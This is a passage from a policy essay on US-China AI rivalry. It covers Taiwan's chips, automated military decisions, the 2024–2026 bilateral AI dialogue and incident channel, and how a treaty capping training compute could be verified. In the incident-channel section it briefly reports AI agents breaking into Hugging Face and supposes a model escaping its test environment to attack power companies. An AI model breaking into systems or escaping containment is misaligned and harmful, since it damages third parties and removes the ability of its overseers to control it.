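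A war that destroyed TSMC's factories would hurt both countries' AI industries, but export controls give China less to lose because they limit its companies' access to TSMC's best chips. Chinese companies still depend on TSMC for the Nvidia chips they import, smuggle or rent abroad. As chips from Huawei and SMIC replace these, China will have less reason for restraint.

A blockade of Taiwan would be a poor way to stop an American lab that was a few months from superintelligence, because the chips already in its data centres would keep running. It would do more damage in a long contest, because training runs can't keep growing without new chips. A Chinese government that expected AGI very soon would therefore have more reason to attack data centres than to attack Taiwan. If it expected a slow contest, it would have little reason to risk a war over chips, since it could wait for its own factories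 to catch up. The AI industry's dependence on Taiwanese chips seems more likely to make a Taiwan crisis worse than to start one.

### Faster decisions in a crisis

Rendall and colleagues worry that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think. If Chinese drones and American ship defences both reacted within seconds, they could misread each other and exchange fire before anyone in Beijing or Washington knew. The leaders would then have to decide how to respond to a battle neither had ordered.

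Nuclear decisions are the most frightening case. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of these weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every government would keep that promise, especially a weaker one that was losing ground. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand", a system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. A state that feared an AI-assisted first strike might want something similar, which could make its launch system more dangerous even if the fear was mistaken.

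Keeping a person in charge doesn't remove every risk. An officer who has two minutes to judge a computer's warning of an attack can reject it, but has little to base that decision on. The American strike on the school in Minab showed a similar problem on a smaller scale, since it happened even though the rules required a person to select the target. An enemy could also deliberately feed false information to an AI system, as could a third country or a terrorist group that wanted to provoke a war.

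AI could also help, because it doesn't panic or get tired. Rendall and colleagues accept that handing some decisions to AI might make those decisions more rational. But they cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who argues that an AI that assumed everyone was acting rationally might have made mistakes during the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Those officials had to consider that the other side was frightened and confused too.

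### Could AI make war less likely?

Kreps thinks that AGI could eventually make relations between the great powers more stable, and that the dangerous time is the period before it arrives, when nobody knows how close a rival is. She therefore argues that fast development could be safer than slow, as long as each side can roughly track the other's progress.

She expects governments to use AGI, once it exists, to forecast the consequences of their actions. It could estimate how badly sanctions would hurt the country imposing them, or how a blockade would affect politics at home and how likely it would be to escalate. Many crises get worse because each side misreads the other. If American and Chinese officials used separate systems that followed shared rules for testing assumptions and presenting results, they might at least agree on which moves were most dangerous, without either country having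 to hand over its models.

AI might also help people check compliance with agreements. Kreps suggests tracking compute, auditing hardware and watching data centres' electricity use, so that states could show restraint without intrusive inspections. These methods would detect a large training run much more easily than they would show what the finished model could do.

Her argument depends heavily on governments and companies being able to see one another's test results and the scale of their training. She partly assumes this openness, then argues that it would calm them. But she admits that a state could end up at a disadvantage if it reveals its progress while its rival hides its own, and that China might see secrecy as an advantage. American companies have similar reasons to keep their best models private.

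Her timetable is also awkward, because on her own theory it would mean a very long dangerous period. In September 2025 she predicted that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, though some systems resembling it would arrive sooner. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, predicted in the same collection that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks such speed is itself the danger, because competing companies and countries will cut corners and international crises will become likely.

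Kreps and Brundage could both be partly right. Leaders would probably behave more calmly if they knew how far ahead the other side was, as long as the gap wasn't alarming. A Chinese government that learned it was two years behind and losing ground might feel less safe than one that could still hope it was nearly level. Openness would help most while the two countries were close. If one had a large lead, it would also need to reassure the other about how it intended to use that lead.

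## Can the two governments cooperate on AI risks while they compete?

American and Chinese officials have talked about AI on and off since 2024. They have agreed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, and that each government should be able to warn the other about a serious AI incident. Neither has publicly agreed to develop AI more slowly or to let the other inspect its data centres.

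### From Geneva to Washington

Biden and Xi arranged the first talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra, one of the people behind the chip controls, led the American side with Seth Center of the State Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, led the Chinese side. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

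Biden and Xi got further in Lima that November. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published the commitment. It covers only the final decision, so a government could keep it and still use AI to detect an attack, recommend a response and choose the targets. They could probably agree because neither leader wanted to let AI make the final decision.

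Under Trump, trade negotiators took over the AI talks. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, he and Xi chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment to manage economic disputes. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue held within the trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

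The two governments reached a deal within a week. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's version, and *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a list from the state news agency Xinhua, gives the Chinese version.

| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
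| Purpose | exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Communication channel | for SI incidents | for AI incidents |
| Agreement to use the term "super intelligence" | yes | not mentioned |

The substance is nearly identical, so the two sides were clearly working from a shared text, but Xinhua left out the new name. A Chinese official who took "SI incidents" literally might think the channel was only for machines far smarter than people.

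### What happened in November?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. In September, Bessent had told CNBC that senior officials would meet there to discuss AI risks and a hotline, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Nine days before the summit, Bessent promised it would advance the dialogue.

It isn't clear whether the officials held a separate session. Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting, carried in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention one. Xinhua reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, and that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The two governments may count this conversation as the promised exchange, but the only result Xinhua reports from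 it is a general plan to map out steps for a stable relationship.

Bessent described a bigger result the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says the leaders agreed that humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions". The promises differ in scope, since a warship's automatic defence against missiles, which may have only seconds to react, would fall under the first but probably not the second.

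Either promise would go well beyond the one made in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account mentions no agreement on military AI, only a general remark by Xi about human control. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Until Beijing confirms the agreement, it is best treated as Bessent's description of a conversation. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

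### An incident channel without instructions

The two governments have said very little about how the incident channel will work. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House didn't define an incident. The original American proposal covered incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Bessent has mentioned runaway agents and "non-state actors", which would include criminals and terrorists. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

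In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Bessent said OpenAI's management was responsible for the attack, but he didn't say whether Washington should have warned Beijing. Although Hugging Face is a private company, Chinese developers use its site heavily, and nobody could have known at first where the agents would go next.

The US government also can't warn China about an incident it doesn't know about. If agents escape from a company's test environment, the company has to notice, work out what happened and tell the government. That could take days, and the agents might do serious damage within hours.

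Chinese officials might not believe even a prompt warning. Suppose an American model escapes and starts attacking Chinese power companies. Washington would call to say that it hadn't ordered the attack, and it would say the same if it had. Chinese officials would have more reason to believe the call if it came before they noticed the attack and included technical details that helped them stop it. But those details could also reveal how the model works or which Chinese systems it had found a way into, so American intelligence agencies might object to sharing them.

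Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set up the original hotline in 1963, after learning during the Cuban missile crisis that an urgent message could take many hours to arrive. It carried written messages rather than calls, and operators were on duty around the clock. The two governments agreed on the equipment and the cable route, but they didn't define what counted as an emergency, because the leaders could judge that for themselves. By this standard, the AI channel needs staff but doesn't need a precise definition of an incident.

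A closer precedent is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accident that could set off a nuclear weapon. The promise was fairly easy to apply because governments owned all the weapons and knew where they were. Private companies own most frontier models, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody knows who is running it.

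China's record with hotlines is also discouraging. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. Beijing has tended to see contact during a crisis as a favour the other side must earn, whereas Washington sees it as most necessary when relations are worst.

For this reason, the two militaries' agreement to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible may be a more useful result of the September summit, though a less noticed one. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups it set up. An officer who sees a drone behaving strangely won't know whether software or a person is responsible. Either way, he needs to reach the other side's officers, and a channel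 run by trade negotiators may not help him much.

### What each side wants from the talks

Bessent wants the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is probably the easiest kind of cooperation, because a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon protects both countries, and either can share it without revealing its best model. But some tests are themselves sensitive. A detailed test on making a pathogen more dangerous contains much of what a terrorist would want to know, and a test of hacking ability can show which kinds of attack a government worries about.

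Washington doesn't want the talks to produce international rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump took the same position in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, after agreeing to the alert system in September, he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A few days after that summit, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, so it is hard to tell how much he wants from the dialogue his officials negotiated.

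China wants nearly the opposite. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for an equal right for every country to develop AI and a central role for the United Nations, and opposed technological barriers between countries. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. These plans would give more say over AI to poorer countries, many of which use Chinese models. They would also let Beijing present American export controls as a violation of other countries' rights.

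China is short of chips, so it would gain from a rule against withholding them. American objections are equally convenient for the United States, which is ahead. Still, China's proposals are more than a tactic against Washington. China already regulates its own AI companies heavily, and Xi has warned Chinese officials as well as foreign audiences about AI's risks.

Neither leader has offered to slow down. Xi asks for coordination and human control, but his government wants AI agents and devices in nearly universal use by 2030. Bessent told CNBC that American labs could slow their research whenever they liked, which leaves the decision to companies that are competing with one another. The dialogue is therefore about accidents and misuse, and does not address the request by more than 1,300 scientists that Washington help develop tools for slowing down.

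An agreement to prevent misuse will be harder to reach than it sounds. If Washington wants to keep powerful models away from criminals, it will eventually ask Beijing to stop Chinese labs from publishing the weights of their most capable models. If Beijing agreed, China would lose much of its influence abroad. China's draft export rules would instead give open-source releases an automatic licence. But Beijing might agree to withhold a model that was unusually good at hacking, because China's enemies could use the published weights too.

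### Does cooperation require an American lead?

Anthropic expects a large American lead to give Washington more leverage over Beijing on AI safety. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models and insisted that competition wouldn't affect the understanding on military AI.

Jeffrey Ding argues that the chip controls meant to give the US a lead in AI will make China less willing to cooperate, while Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Samm Sacks worry more about talk of a race to dominance. In a November editorial, the state-run China Daily accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting exports to China.

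The events of November count against the strongest version of Ding's objection. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on rented chips on November 16, and three days later Xi met Trump warmly and called for more coordination on AI. Chip controls don't prevent talks, but they may limit what talks can achieve. Nothing agreed so far has required China to give anything up. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who think the new curbs will test how long the good relations last.

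China has previously broken off safety talks over Taiwan. It cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited the island, and it suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales there. Ding is right that Beijing uses such talks to punish Washington, but it hasn't yet broken them off over chip controls.

Pressure has also worked at least once. In 2015 the Obama administration prepared sanctions over Chinese theft of trade secrets, and Xi then promised that his government wouldn't steal them through hacking for commercial gain. Security companies saw such hacking fall for a while, although Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military at the time may explain part of the drop. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

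That case helps Anthropic's argument less than it seems to, because Xi got something in return for agreeing: Obama could hold back the sanctions. Anthropic wants to keep and tighten the chip controls whatever China does about safety, and American negotiators have left the controls out of the AI talks, so Beijing would gain no chips by cooperating. Washington can't fully protect its lead with the controls while also offering to relax them in exchange for an agreement.

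The nuclear record suggests that a large lead by one side helps some agreements and hinders others. In 1946, when only America had atomic bombs, it offered to put them under international control once a system of inspections was in place. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it would have had to give up its own bomb project first. The superpowers signed their first limits on long-range missiles only in 1972, when their arsenals were much closer in size. But they had set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests in 1963, while America was still far ahead.

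China's policy fits this pattern. It has refused to join American and Russian talks on limiting nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. It would probably also refuse if Washington, with a two-year lead in AI, proposed that both countries freeze their most powerful models. The two countries could still warn each other about accidents despite such a lead, since China would lose nothing by doing so. Agreement on limits looks more likely when they are nearly equal, especially if both governments fear losing control of the technology. In the game models, a mutual pause is also easiest to sustain under those conditions.

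The critics' argument has a weakness too. If America dropped its controls and China caught up, Beijing might feel secure enough to accept limits, or it might decide that it could win. Ding and Ó hÉigeartaigh can't rule out the second possibility, just as Anthropic can't rule out a Chinese refusal. Officials could at least stop promising "global dominance" while keeping the chip controls, to find out whether language matters as much as Sacks and Ó hÉigeartaigh think.

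### What inspectors could check

A treaty restricting the most powerful models would need a limit that inspectors could measure. The usual suggestion is a cap on the compute used to train a model. Inspectors would then need a list of both countries' advanced chips, a way to check what those chips were doing, and a way to find chips that weren't on the list.

Some of the checks an AI agreement would need are possible today. Satellites can spot large data centres from their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and Nvidia keeps records of its sales. Americans can download many Chinese models, but the best American models can't be downloaded, so a fair agreement would have to give Chinese testers some kind of access to them.

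Satellite images can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show them a record of the training run that had produced those weights. The inspectors could then repeat small parts of the run to check that the record was genuine.

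Inspectors could catch a forbidden run by examining a small random sample of a country's chips. If a fraction f of the chips took part in the run, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)^n. Suppose a country has 2 million chips and uses 100,000 of them, or 5 percent, for a secret run. Inspectors who examined 59 randomly chosen chips would have a 95 percent chance of catching it. If the run used only 10,000 chips, they would need to examine 598 for the same chance.

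But the calculation assumes all the chips are on the list. If the country trained its model on 100,000 chips it had never declared, inspectors could examine every declared chip and find nothing. This is a serious problem because smuggled chips may supply a third of China's AI compute, and nobody outside China has a reliable record of where they are. Chips made in China will also be hard for foreigners to count. On the other hand, the November rule on rented chips gives sellers a reason to ask who is using their hardware, which inspectors would also want to know.

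Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit on compute. If the compute needed to reach the same ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 11,000 in two years. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would subject additional ordinary companies to inspection.

A promise to keep people in charge of military decisions is even harder to verify. An inspector who watched an officer approve each target couldn't easily tell whether the system would also fire without his approval, and engineers could remove the approval step with a software update after the inspection. The promise still has some value because each military has its own reasons to want control over its weapons, but neither side could rely on the other to keep it in a war.

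Cold War missile treaties worked partly because it took years to build enough extra missiles to change the balance. The chips and buildings needed to train a frontier model are somewhat similar, since they also take time to build. A finished model is more like a biological weapon, because it is easy to hide and quick to copy. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. An AI treaty would therefore need a way to detect a forbidden model during training.

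Washington could try to get a fuller list of chips by offering to sell China better ones if Chinese companies registered all those they already had. This would use the controls as leverage, as Obama used sanctions. But the offer may be losing its appeal. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they can already buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own supply. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If they catch up, inspectors will need Huawei's sales records as well as Nvidia's, and Washington will have much less to offer in exchange.
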